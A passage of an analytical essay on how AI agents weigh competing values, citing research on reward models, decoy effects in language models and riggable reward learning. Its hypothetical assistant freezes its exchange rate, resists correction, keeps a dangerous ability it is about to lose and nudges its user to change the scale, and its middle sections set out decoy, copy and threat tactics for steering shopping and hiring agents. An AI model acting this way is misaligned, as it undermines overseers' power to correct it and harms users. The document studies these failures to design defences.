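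No method can fully correct for this using comparisons alone, because even unlimited comparisons don't always show which answer has the higher average value, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. The standard method does rank answers correctly if the disagreements are similar for every answer, and this may often be close enough.

They also tested what happens when developers mix standards, using a public dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a reward model trained on the harmlessness data scored the unsafe answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, with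 little change in how well the model judged helpfulness. The experiment shows the danger of mixing standards, but it doesn't show the size of the effect in the table because the researchers didn't vary the alternatives.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) varied the options used to train a reward model. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions to the training data, the highest scores went to those about art.

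Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original. For example, suppose the possible answers form a square and the data contain answers at three of its corners. The two opposite corners get 0.375 each, and the corner between them gets 0.25. If a fourth answer is added close to one of the opposite corners, that pair shares 0.42, the other opposite corner gets 0.34, and the corner between them gets 0.24. With these weights, the scores for food, art and romance barely changed when the copies were added.

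This is the same idea as giving every option a size and splitting that size between copies, and someone must again choose the space of possible answers. Several choices of that space gave similar results for Paris. Procaccia and colleagues stress that they constructed the case to show the problem, and that nobody knows how common it is in real data. Their guarantee also covers only near-copies, which raters value almost equally, so it doesn't cover the sloppy harmful answer, which raters can easily tell from the complete one.

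### Do the models themselves learn relative values?

A trained language model can also learn from rewards described in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers can therefore give models the same kinds of tests that revealed relative valuation in people.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with one task. Its follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), used five tasks and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models chose between imaginary slot machines in fixed pairs or triplets, and after each choice they saw what every machine in the set paid. They then chose between machines from different sets.

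In one task, the machines came in pairs with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A model that had learned only which machine was better in each pair might prefer the $18 machine to the $21 one. In the final test, a perfect player would choose the machine that ranked higher in its own pair 62.5% of the time. The models did so 72.1% of the time, and 92.6% of the time when the prompt also stated how the payoffs in each round compared.

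Across all five tasks, adding these comparisons raised accuracy during learning from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it in the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show the same trade-off. Hayes and colleagues also fitted the language models' choices with a mixture of relative and actual rewards, as Bavard and colleagues did for people. The relative share averaged 0.13 with neutral prompts and 0.26 with comparisons, so the models learned mostly about actual rewards.

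The effect doesn't seem to come only from training on human feedback. Gemma 7B, which was trained only to predict text, chose the machine with the better standing 61% of the time with neutral prompts and 91% with comparisons. With neutral prompts, differences in relative value predicted the activity of 3% of the units in the model's final layer, while differences in actual value predicted the activity of 19%. With comparisons, the figures were 72% and 2%.

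*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) is a journal article that appears to report the same experiments, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The models tested are also old by now. In the first study, telling the models to estimate each machine's average payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Newer models often reason before they answer, which may have a similar effect.

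These tests involve only one kind of reward, so they can't show that the way a model trades off, say, time against privacy depends on the available options. They are more relevant to assistants that keep notes on their own experience. Such an assistant should record how well each tool worked, not only which was better.

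## How others could steer an agent by changing its options

An AI agent often chooses from options that other people supply. Sellers write the listings that a shopping assistant compares, and applicants write the CVs that a hiring assistant ranks. If the agent's scale depends on its options, these people may be able to change its choice without improving their own offer or lying about it. In the example of the user's files, the contractor gets the work once the assistant can also publish the files.

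### How bad an unchosen option must be

Under min-max normalization with fixed weights, the number of hours the assistant will give up for one privacy point is

e = (w₂/w₁) · (R₁/R₂)

where R₁ is the range of hours on the menu and R₂ is the range of privacy points. If a new option makes R₂ k times as large and leaves R₁ alone, the rate becomes e/k.

Suppose B saves a fewer hours than A but protects b more privacy points. The assistant prefers B as long as e · b is greater than a, so the new option reverses this preference when

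k > e · b / a

The right-hand side is the factor by which B was winning. For the user's files it is 2.5 × 4 / 4 = 2.5, so the range for privacy has to grow from 4 points to more than 10. Since the best privacy score is 8, the lowest must fall below −2, the same threshold as before. If B had been winning by a factor of 100, the range would have to grow a hundredfold.

Close decisions are therefore the easiest to manipulate, but someone who can add a sufficiently terrible option can reverse a decision with any margin. Oddly, adding an option that is terrible for one value makes that value count for less. A contractor who wants privacy to count for less would make terrible violations of privacy possible, and a privacy campaigner would add an option that wastes an enormous amount of time, so that saving time counts for less.

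### Copies and threats

Someone can also influence rules that use an average by adding copies of an existing option. Suppose the assistant uses mean-max normalization and counts each option equally, and the contractor lists the same service under four names. Most of the options now save ten hours, so the average moves closer to the maximum and the scale for hours shrinks. A privacy point is worth 2.33 hours with one listing but 0.78 hours with four, so the contractor gets the files. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns of this kind of problem, saying that methods that list all possible actions may be open to "adversarial enumeration".

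Threats are a third way to change the scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns of extortion under min-max normalization but doesn't explain how it would work. There seem to be two ways it could.

The first is a side effect of the threat. Suppose the contractor already has a copy of the files and threatens to publish them unless the assistant replies to an email. The assistant replies and loses nothing by doing so. But ignoring the email was also an available policy, so the assistant's range now includes publication. The value of a privacy point falls to 0.23 hours, so the assistant sends the contractor the rest of the work. A person who received such a threat would presumably become more careful about privacy.

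If the agent scales by expected values, the threat works only if it is credible enough. If ignoring the email would leave privacy at x points when the contractor carries out the threat and 6 points when it doesn't, the chance of the contractor carrying it out must be above 8/(6 − x). An extortionist can make up for low credibility by threatening something worse, because the chance must be above 19% when x is −36 but only above 1% when x is −794.

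The second way is to demand far more than the threatened harm warrants. Suppose the assistant must either hand over some hours of the user's work or let an extortionist reveal something private. As with the lie that would prevent a pinprick, the size of what is at stake cancels out, so the assistant gives in if privacy has even slightly more weight than time. It would do so even if the extortionist demanded a thousand hours of work and threatened to reveal only the user's shoe size.

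At a fixed rate of 1.5 hours per point, the assistant never gives up more than that for each point under threat. This protects it from absurd demands, but it would still give up as many as 60 hours to prevent a loss of 40 points. A policy of refusing all threats might work better, since nobody would gain by making them, but that is a separate question from how the assistant scales its values.

The table compares the rules on all three routes. The second column gives a threshold privacy score for each rule. Adding an option that saves no time and scores below this threshold switches the assistant's choice from in-house processing to the contractor.

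| Rule | Added option must score below | Can copies change the scale? | Can a threat change the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | −2 | No | Yes |
| Mean-max, options counted equally | −10 | Yes | Yes |
| Variance, options counted equally | −3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Variance, with a measure that gives the added option a size of 0.1% | −113 | No, if the agent recognizes them | Yes, if the threat is bad enough |
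| Fixed scaling | No score is low enough | No | No |

Adding copies of options can change the scale under variance normalization, but no number of copies of A, B or C would change this choice. The measure protects against copies only if the agent recognizes them as copies, so a contractor who wanted to fool the agent would describe each listing slightly differently.

### False information

An agent with a fixed scale still relies on what it is told about each option. The contractor might falsely say its staff will see only part of the files. If the assistant then raises the contractor's privacy score from 4 to 6, the contractor beats in-house processing 19 to 18 at the fixed rate.

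Shopping agents seem easy to influence through changes to product listings. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) finds that modest changes to a product's title can noticeably shift how often AI agents choose it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that they responded to ratings, prices and nudges far more strongly than people did. The models treated customer ratings as almost decisive, although ratings are often a poor guide to a product's objective quality, so a seller who can fake ratings has little need to manipulate which options the agent sees.

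An agent can check a false claim by asking for evidence or looking for independent reviews. However, someone who adds a real but terrible option may have made no false claim for the agent to check.

### Decoys and human shoppers

Since 1982, marketing researchers have studied whether unchosen options change people's choices. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, published that year, Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products. Each choice included a target and a competitor, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers then added a decoy that was worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. When 93 of the students chose again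 two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was smaller. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues think many of the students repeated their earlier answers.

They also varied where they placed the decoy, so their results can be used to test whether range scaling explains the effect. In the beer example, the target costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while the competitor costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Min-max normalization with equal weights gives them the same score. The table shows how far ahead the target should be after each decoy is added, both under this method and under a simpler rule that gives a product one point for each rival it beats on each attribute and half a point for each tie. The last column shows the average gain across all six products.

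| Decoy | Target's lead under min-max | Target's lead when counting ranks | Observed gain in target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 13 points |
| $1.80, quality 30 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 13 points |
| $2.20, quality 40 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 8 points |
| $2.20, quality 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 points |

Min-max normalization correctly predicts that the last decoy will be the least effective, since that decoy doesn't stretch either range. But it wrongly predicts that the second decoy will work better than the first. Huber and colleagues conclude that stretching the range is "not sufficient" to explain the effect. Counting ranks explains why the first two decoys worked equally well, but wrongly predicts that the third would work best.

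*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that adding up ranks can produce the decoy effect in general. It also proves that this method can't produce the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option over two more extreme ones. *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* (Ariely and Wallsten, 1995) offers a different explanation of the decoy effect, which is that people look for ways to simplify a choice. The target clearly beats the decoy, so it is easy to settle on.

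The effect also depends heavily on how the options are presented. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies for *The Limits of Attraction*. They found a significant decoy effect in four of the five cases where numbers alone described the products, and in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute directly. The table shows two of their comparisons, in which the only difference was whether people saw a number or a picture.

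| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles | Chance of winning as part of a wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

The gambles are more evidence against range scaling. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. The decoy doesn't widen the range of either attribute, so min-max normalization predicts no effect. But the target's share rose by 16 points when people saw the probabilities as percentages.

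With realistic products, a decoy sometimes seemed to hurt the option it resembled. When Frederick and colleagues added a watered-down grape drink to a choice between cherry and grape drinks, the share of people choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Decoys may still have a small effect in real shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings, and used other purchases in the same shop on the same day to infer what else was available. A wine did better against its rival when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, an effect of about 1%. The shops didn't choose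 their wines at random, so something else about the shops could explain part of the effect.

### Decoys and language models

Language models usually read about products as numbers and text, the format in which people are most susceptible to decoys. In an early test, *Instructed to Bias* (2023) gave them product choices based on the 1982 experiment. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested for the same effect in recruitment by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates for each of six jobs. In one example, a candidate for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and a rival had six and three. The decoy candidate had two and five, worse than the first candidate on both.

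Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the first candidate for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five of them. The average effect was larger for GPT-4, and warning the models about decoys didn't remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, fake CV that is slightly worse than their real one. An old CV left in the database could have the same effect by accident.

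Min-max normalization would also favour the first candidate, the target, because the decoy stretches the range for clinical experience from three years to four. But Valkanova and Yordanov also tested candidates who were better than the target and couldn't be hired because they had no work permit. Suppose such a candidate has four years of clinical experience and eight of patient care. Including this candidate in the normalization would stretch the range for patient care, the target's strength, and so favour the rival, while leaving the candidate out would change nothing. The researchers instead found some evidence, though less consistent, that such candidates helped the target.

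People show the same pattern. According to *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), a 1996 study by Highhouse found no significant difference in size between the effects of inferior decoys and those of superior but unavailable ones. The 2026 paper suggests that seeing one option brings similar options to mind, which would explain both effects without a change of scale.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found four context effects in GPT models, including the compromise effect and cases where a decoy made the models less likely to choose the option it resembled. The models were also sensitive to decoys when asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how most people use them. No single rule discussed so far predicts all of these effects.

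In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. They gave it customer messages and news articles to classify, and measured the odds between the correct label and the most plausible wrong one. On the customer messages, adding a third label typically changed these odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even after they allowed for random variation between identical requests. On the news articles, adding a topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability was enough to change the odds. With 255 labels on the list, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2 to 3.

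Jev showed the opposite of the decoy effect. A label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from it, raising the odds of the correct answer by about 10%. The task also involved no competing values, so range scaling can't explain the result.

Other studies find large effects from the way a list is presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six conditions of rational choice and found that models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives. The largest violations came from models that strongly favoured options in certain positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates sellers and platforms exploiting AI shoppers. It gives a decoy a bonus of 0.4 and the best page position a bonus of 1.3. The decoy bonus is an assumption based on earlier research, so the simulation isn't further evidence that decoys work.

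Irrelevant information about an option can change a model's choice. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) asked five models to choose the best product under a stated rule, and showed them reviews of features that the rule didn't mention. On average, the reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing an inferior product. Switching the reviews from the best product to an inferior one shifted that probability by about 17 percentage points, but switching from criticism to praise shifted it by only about 2, so a product seems to have benefited more from being reviewed at all than from being praised.

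These experiments show that people who supply options can influence language models, but give little reason to think the models use anything like min-max normalization. A designer can't assume a model will be safe from decoys just because its instructions state a fixed exchange rate. And an agent programmed to use a menu-based scale would be vulnerable even if its underlying model ignored decoys.

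### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to ignore options that the agent would never take, but deleting only dominated options isn't enough, as Ecoffet and Lehman pointed out. A manipulator could make publication save 11 hours, more than any other option, so that it isn't dominated. The assistant still wouldn't choose publication, but under min-max normalization it would again choose the contractor over in-house processing, by 1.82 to 1.55. If the assistant instead deleted every option it wouldn't choose, only one would remain and there would be no range to divide by.

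Weighting options by their probability limits the effect of far-fetched ones. The agent has to estimate the probabilities itself, because a manipulator would exaggerate them. Even then, a far-fetched option with a bad enough outcome can still change the agent's choice, though mean-max normalization protects against this much better than variance normalization. At a probability of 0.1%, publication changes the choice under mean-max only if its privacy score is below about −2,670, compared with −113 under variance.

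A designer could also cap how far the scale can move. Suppose the assistant starts from a reference rate of 2.5 hours per privacy point and can at most halve or double it. The rate then never falls below 1.25 hours, so no added option can make the assistant choose the contractor over in-house processing. The cap protects every choice that has a margin of more than a factor of two at the reference rate, but closer decisions remain open to manipulation. The cap must also apply to the reference rate, not the most recent one. Otherwise, adding two options in turn could lower the rate from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.63. Someone still has to choose the reference rate, which is most of the work in setting up fixed scaling.

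Another defence is to delete options the agent didn't choose and check whether its decision changes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. When "not at all important" is among the answers, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, these might change to 75% and 15%, even though the deleted answer had very little probability. In the case of the user's files, deleting the option to publish would switch the agent back to in-house processing and reveal the problem.

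Deleting options one at a time isn't enough, though. If there are two equally bad ways to publish the files, deleting either one leaves the range unchanged, so the decision passes the test. The agent would have to delete groups of options, and with ten options there are 511 groups of unchosen ones. The test can also raise false alarms. On the original menu, deleting the option of leaving the files alone turns the win for in-house processing into a tie, although nobody has tampered with anything. Random variation causes further false alarms in some models. When Rajput and colleagues sent Jev the same request three times, its answers differed for about 40% of the items.

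When a decision fails the test, the agent knows that its choice depends on the other options, but not which choice is right. It could ask the user or fall back on a fixed exchange rate. Asking takes the user's time, and a manipulator could keep interrupting the user by adding options that make decisions fail the test.

A developer can also have a language model score each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, and adding labels then had almost no effect on the relative scores of the others. But choosing the label with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% with separate scoring and 85% with the whole list. Seeing the alternatives presumably helps the model notice which label fits best, so a developer who hides them to prevent manipulation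 may also withhold useful information.

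## What happens when the agent can change its own options

An agent changes its own options whenever it earns money, learns to use a tool or gets a new permission. If its scale for weighing values depends on its options, its exchange rates between those values change too. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to interfere with its own scale.

### More power, different weights

Suppose someone is torn between two moral views. One is total hedonism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, so that a million happy lives are a million times as good as one. Under the other, each further gain matters less than the one before. A critic of min-max normalization over policies asks what happens if this person goes from controlling one eight-billionth of the universe to controlling all of it. Under total hedonism, the gap between the best and worst outcomes they could bring about grows eight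 billion times. Under the view with diminishing returns, it might grow only 2 or 100 times. Min-max divides each view's values by that view's gap, so the weight total hedonism gives a happy life falls by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion relative to the other view.

The person's moral convictions haven't changed. The critic finds it strange that an AI trying to work out people's values would reach different conclusions about two people who differ only in how capable they are. Considering only what a person could realistically do doesn't help much, because "a person" could mean this person, a typical person or the most capable person alive, and each gives different weights.

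A defender of the rule replies that the gap measures how much each view has at stake in whether the person works for or against it. That amount is enormous if the person is about to program a powerful AI, but this doesn't explain why total hedonism should lose nearly all its influence over whether to visit a sick friend this afternoon. One could answer that total hedonism gains influence over much larger decisions in exchange, as in the case of the two lies, where it lost the decision about the pinprick and won the one about the million lives. That seems fair if the larger decisions actually come up, but if the person could seize the universe and never seriously considers it, total hedonism gets nothing in return.

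### Normalizing only once

The defender accepts that these weights would keep shifting over time, and proposes to normalize only once, at a chosen moment. The choice of moment can matter a great deal. Suppose one value will settle at either 0 or 1 within the next day, after which no action can change it by more than one ten-billionth. A second value stays at 0 unless the person does the same thing every day for ten years, after which it becomes 1. Today both values have a range of 1. In two days, the second will still have a range of 1 if the person has kept up the daily task, but the first may have a range of only one ten-billionth. Min-max normalization at that point would give that tiny difference as much weight as the whole ten-year project.

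The critic objects that people who fix their weights at one moment will almost certainly regret it, which suggests a flaw in the idea. The defender first replies that any rule based on differences in future expected value has this problem. That is true, but it makes regret a drawback of all such rules, and a fixed exchange rate avoids it. The second reply, which seems better, is that this isn't regret in the usual sense, because the person still holds both values and disagrees only with the earlier weights. In the example, someone who normalized today would go on ignoring the sliver, and would be right to, whatever the rule recommended two days later. But this reply works only because today happens to be the sensible moment to normalize, and min-max offers no way to tell which moment that is.

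### Why an agent would freeze its scale

The agent may act before its options change. Suppose the assistant will decide tomorrow what to do with the user's files, and learns today that publishing them (D) will be possible by then. With today's options, in-house processing (B) beats the contractor (A) by 1.6 to 1.0. The assistant knows that once D is available, its scale will change and it will choose A. By today's scale, that would lose 0.6, the equivalent of six hours of the user's time or 2.4 privacy points. The assistant would therefore give up anything worth less than 0.6 to block D, or to write today's exchange rate into its settings so that D wouldn't affect its choice. Even if D had only a 10% chance of becoming available, the assistant would give up as much as 36 minutes of the user's time.

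The reasoning doesn't depend on min-max. An agent that can modify itself will compare its future versions by its current scale. A version that keeps this scale will do at least as well by it as a version that switches, so an agent with a moving scale tends to give itself a fixed one. The exception is a change that the agent regards as learning. If the user will say tomorrow how much privacy matters, and the assistant already treats that answer as evidence about what it should aim for, it has a reason to wait before fixing its scale.

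In this example the assistant looks cautious because it tries to keep itself from being able to publish the files. But suppose it can publish them today, and its designer plans to remove that ability tomorrow. On today's scale A scores 0.31 higher than B, but without D the assistant would choose B. So it would give up about three hours of the user's time to keep a dangerous ability that it never intends to use.

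A frozen scale protects the assistant from money pumps, but the assistant freezes whichever scale it has when it first can. Suppose the user would really trade 1.5 hours for a privacy point, and D is available one day in ten. With a moving scale, the assistant wrongly uses the contractor one day in ten, and each mistake loses the user the equivalent of two hours. If it freezes the scale on an ordinary day, it stops making the mistake, although that day's rate of 2.5 could mislead it in other decisions. If it freezes the scale on a day when D is available, it makes the mistake every day. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct the rate.

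In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar danger when AI systems serve people whose preferences change. In their main example, an AI can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to draw him back in if he loses interest. They call this "reward lock-in". Updating the AI's information about Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because by then he will ask to stay as he is.

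### When the agent judges by the scale it ends up with

A designer could try to remove the incentive to freeze by having the assistant judge each plan by the scale in force when the plan is complete. The assistant then has no reason to preserve today's scale, but it has a reason to seek one that gives high totals. Making publication possible raises the best available total from 1.60 to 1.91, so the assistant would try to get permission to publish the files, although it would never publish them. It would do this even if getting permission wasted three hours of the user's time. Every remaining option would then save three hours less, but min-max scores measure each option from the worst one, so the best total would still be 1.91.

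Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on making decisions when one's values will change, raises a similar objection to min-max normalization. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each one becomes the new bottom of his scale and raises the value of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. Pettigrew says this can't be right, because people can't make things better for themselves by imagining something bad. Michael doesn't do this on purpose, but an agent that judged its options by the scale it would end up with might.

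The assistant's incentive also depends on where its scales place zero. If zero stays at no hours saved and no privacy points, instead of moving to the worst option, the best total falls from 2.60 to 1.09 when publication becomes possible. The assistant would then avoid getting permission. Pettigrew shows that zeros, which cancel out on a single scale, matter when different choices lead to different scales. The agent's designer therefore has to choose the zeros as well as the units, and that choice can reverse the agent's behaviour.

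AI systems that serve people have the same incentive when they judge by the preferences people end up with. Suppose Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at +100. Carroll and colleagues calculate that an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that judges everything by his final preferences will convert him even if it has only one step. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first AI, and that the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the second.

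### When an agent gains nothing by changing its scale

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the general problem of an agent that acts while still learning which reward function it should maximize. They define three kinds of learning process:

- Riggable: the agent's policy affects which reward function it can expect to end up with.
- Unriggable: the expected reward function, meaning the average of the possible ones weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does.
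- Uninfluenceable: the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change them.

In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother. If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

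A riggable process can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point on both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 as a banker, while asking the father yields 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the mother is worse on both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse on every reward function it might learn. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a choice under some reassignment of its reward functions.

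But an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin flip determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal of a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

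The same conditions apply to an agent's scale. The number by which the agent multiplies value i in its total is wᵢ/sᵢ. If the zeros are fixed, its scale is unriggable when, at every stage,

the expected value of wᵢ/sᵢ is the same for every policy the agent could follow

for every value i. The min-max scale fails this test, since getting permission to publish raises the range for privacy. The chess example shows that passing the test isn't enough. To be sure that the agent can't gain by shifting its weights, the designer has to make the scale uninfluenceable, so that the multipliers depend only on facts the agent cannot alter. A fixed exchange rate meets this condition, and so does a rate that the agent discovers but has no part in creating.

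Reachable-set scaling can also meet this requirement if the agent calculates the range once, over every plan open to it at the start. Some of those plans already include getting permission to publish. But the plans also include everything the agent could do with any power it might acquire, which brings back the problem of the person who could take over the universe.

### One value against another

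An agent that scales its values may also contain parts that compete with each other. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that under Nash voting, one theory's player could steer the agent into situations where another theory has a great deal at stake. That theory's player would use up its votes preventing a disaster and have none left for later decisions. For example, the rule-based player in their trolley experiments could lead the agent to the doomsday switch, and the utilitarian player, which has more to lose, would have to use its votes to keep the agent from using it.

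Ecoffet and Lehman didn't test whether this happens. A threat would presumably work only if the player with less to lose could make it with fewer votes than its opponent needed to block it. They suggest borrowing existing methods for encouraging cooperation between separate learning agents.

Their variance voting doesn't create this incentive, because it has no players with budgets and the agent chooses each action without considering the effect on its own scale. But an agent can change its scale without trying to. In a parallel example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI ignores changes in a person's preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the AI encourages him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

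### Fixing the scale in advance

Normalizing once seems the simplest remedy, but it works only if the agent can't affect the result. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an AI told to maximize the reward function in an envelope. The AI can't change its goal if the instruction refers to the function that was there an hour ago, but it can write its own if the instruction refers to the one that will be there in an hour. Likewise, if the designer plans to normalize the assistant's values next Monday, the assistant can arrange which options it has that day. To prevent this, the designer would need to normalize before the assistant starts work, when nobody knows much about what it will be able to do.

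Another remedy is to use a hypothetical situation, such as an idealized past moment when the agent was behind a veil of ignorance about its future options. Normalizing over a fundamental prior is one version of this. Armstrong and colleagues propose another, in which the AI maximizes the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

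They tested the idea in a small grid world based on the child and the parents. The agent can collect money or a stethoscope, and it loses 0.1 points per step. A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears and splits its goal evenly between the two careers if it asks nobody. A counterfactual agent maximizes the goal it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. The table shows how well each agent's best policy does, taking the mother's answer as correct.

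| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's actual reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent knows what its parents would tell it but avoids asking them and goes for the money. An assistant with a scale it can rig might similarly avoid asking its user about privacy if the answer would lower its total.

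The counterfactual agent does well partly because the table uses that agent's own standard. If the default policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct. For the user's files, the designer would have to decide whether an assistant following the default policy could have published them, and so choose between 0.23 and 2.5 hours per privacy point. This remedy removes the agent's incentive to manipulate its scale, but someone must still choose the scale. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI that serves only the preferences people would have had without it gives up helping them develop better ones.

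### Letting people set the scale

The user or another outsider could set the exchange rate instead, and correct it later if it turns out badly. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If a low value for privacy made its work easier, the assistant could keep reminding the user how many hours the contractor would save. The designer could avoid this by asking the user before switching the assistant on, or by asking people the assistant can't influence, but then the user couldn't correct a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues hope for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify, but don't provide one.

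This seems to be the most serious difficulty for any remedy. If nobody can change the scale, the agent can't manipulate it, but the designer has to get it right in advance. Letting people correct the scale later removes that requirement, but the agent may then try to influence them.

People also judge some trade-offs unreliably. The defender of once-only normalization considers asking people how strongly they approve of various examples, but notes that this wouldn't overcome scope insensitivity, the tendency to react much the same to a harm whether it affects a few people or many. This bias matters little when an agent's options affect only one user's files, but it becomes a serious problem when they affect millions of people.

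### Averaging over past and future scales

People also face the choice between binding themselves and letting their later values decide. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can make an irreversible decision to join a pension scheme that will donate 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to join now, but knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he joins, he binds his future self to his present values, as the assistant does when it writes today's exchange rate into its settings.

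Pettigrew argues that people should maximize a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. If a person gives the present self the most weight, as seems natural, the weights shift as time passes, so their preferences change and someone could exploit that person. Equal weights avoid this, but they require a person to care as much about the values of a self fifty years away as about their current ones. Pettigrew thinks this would alienate people from their own decisions, and prefers to deny that being exploitable is irrational. Any preferences that would protect someone from a particular exploiter would serve them worse in some other decision.

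Alienation seems a less serious objection for an office assistant, so a designer might reasonably choose equal weights. Suppose D is available one day in ten. If the assistant averages its daily scales, a privacy point is worth about 2.27 hours, and the assistant uses in-house processing every day. The average works here because the range for hours stays the same, which makes the daily scales easy to compare. When every range changes, the designer needs another common scale to combine the daily ones. The assistant could also shift the average by making D available more often, so the designer would have to estimate in advance the proportion of days when D is available and keep to that estimate.

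### Keeping the question open

The critic of min-max normalization would rather not commit to any procedure yet, because people may eventually work out what their true values are and should keep their options open until then. The critic sees normalization as second best, for cases where time or competition forces a decision. The defender doubts that there are true values to find, since different assumptions about a person yield different values and nobody has a principled way to choose among the assumptions. But even someone who agrees with the defender might want to avoid committing to a scale that they would later reject.

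An agent can't keep the question open by doing nothing. If the assistant leaves the files alone, it gives up six hours and two privacy points compared with in-house processing, so inaction is worse however time is weighed against privacy. Carroll and colleagues offer a more useful rule for preferences that change. The AI considers only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have, and it discards any that another such policy improves on. They find that each of the eight objectives they compare, including this one, either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. This rule is too cautious, since inaction is often the only policy that passes.

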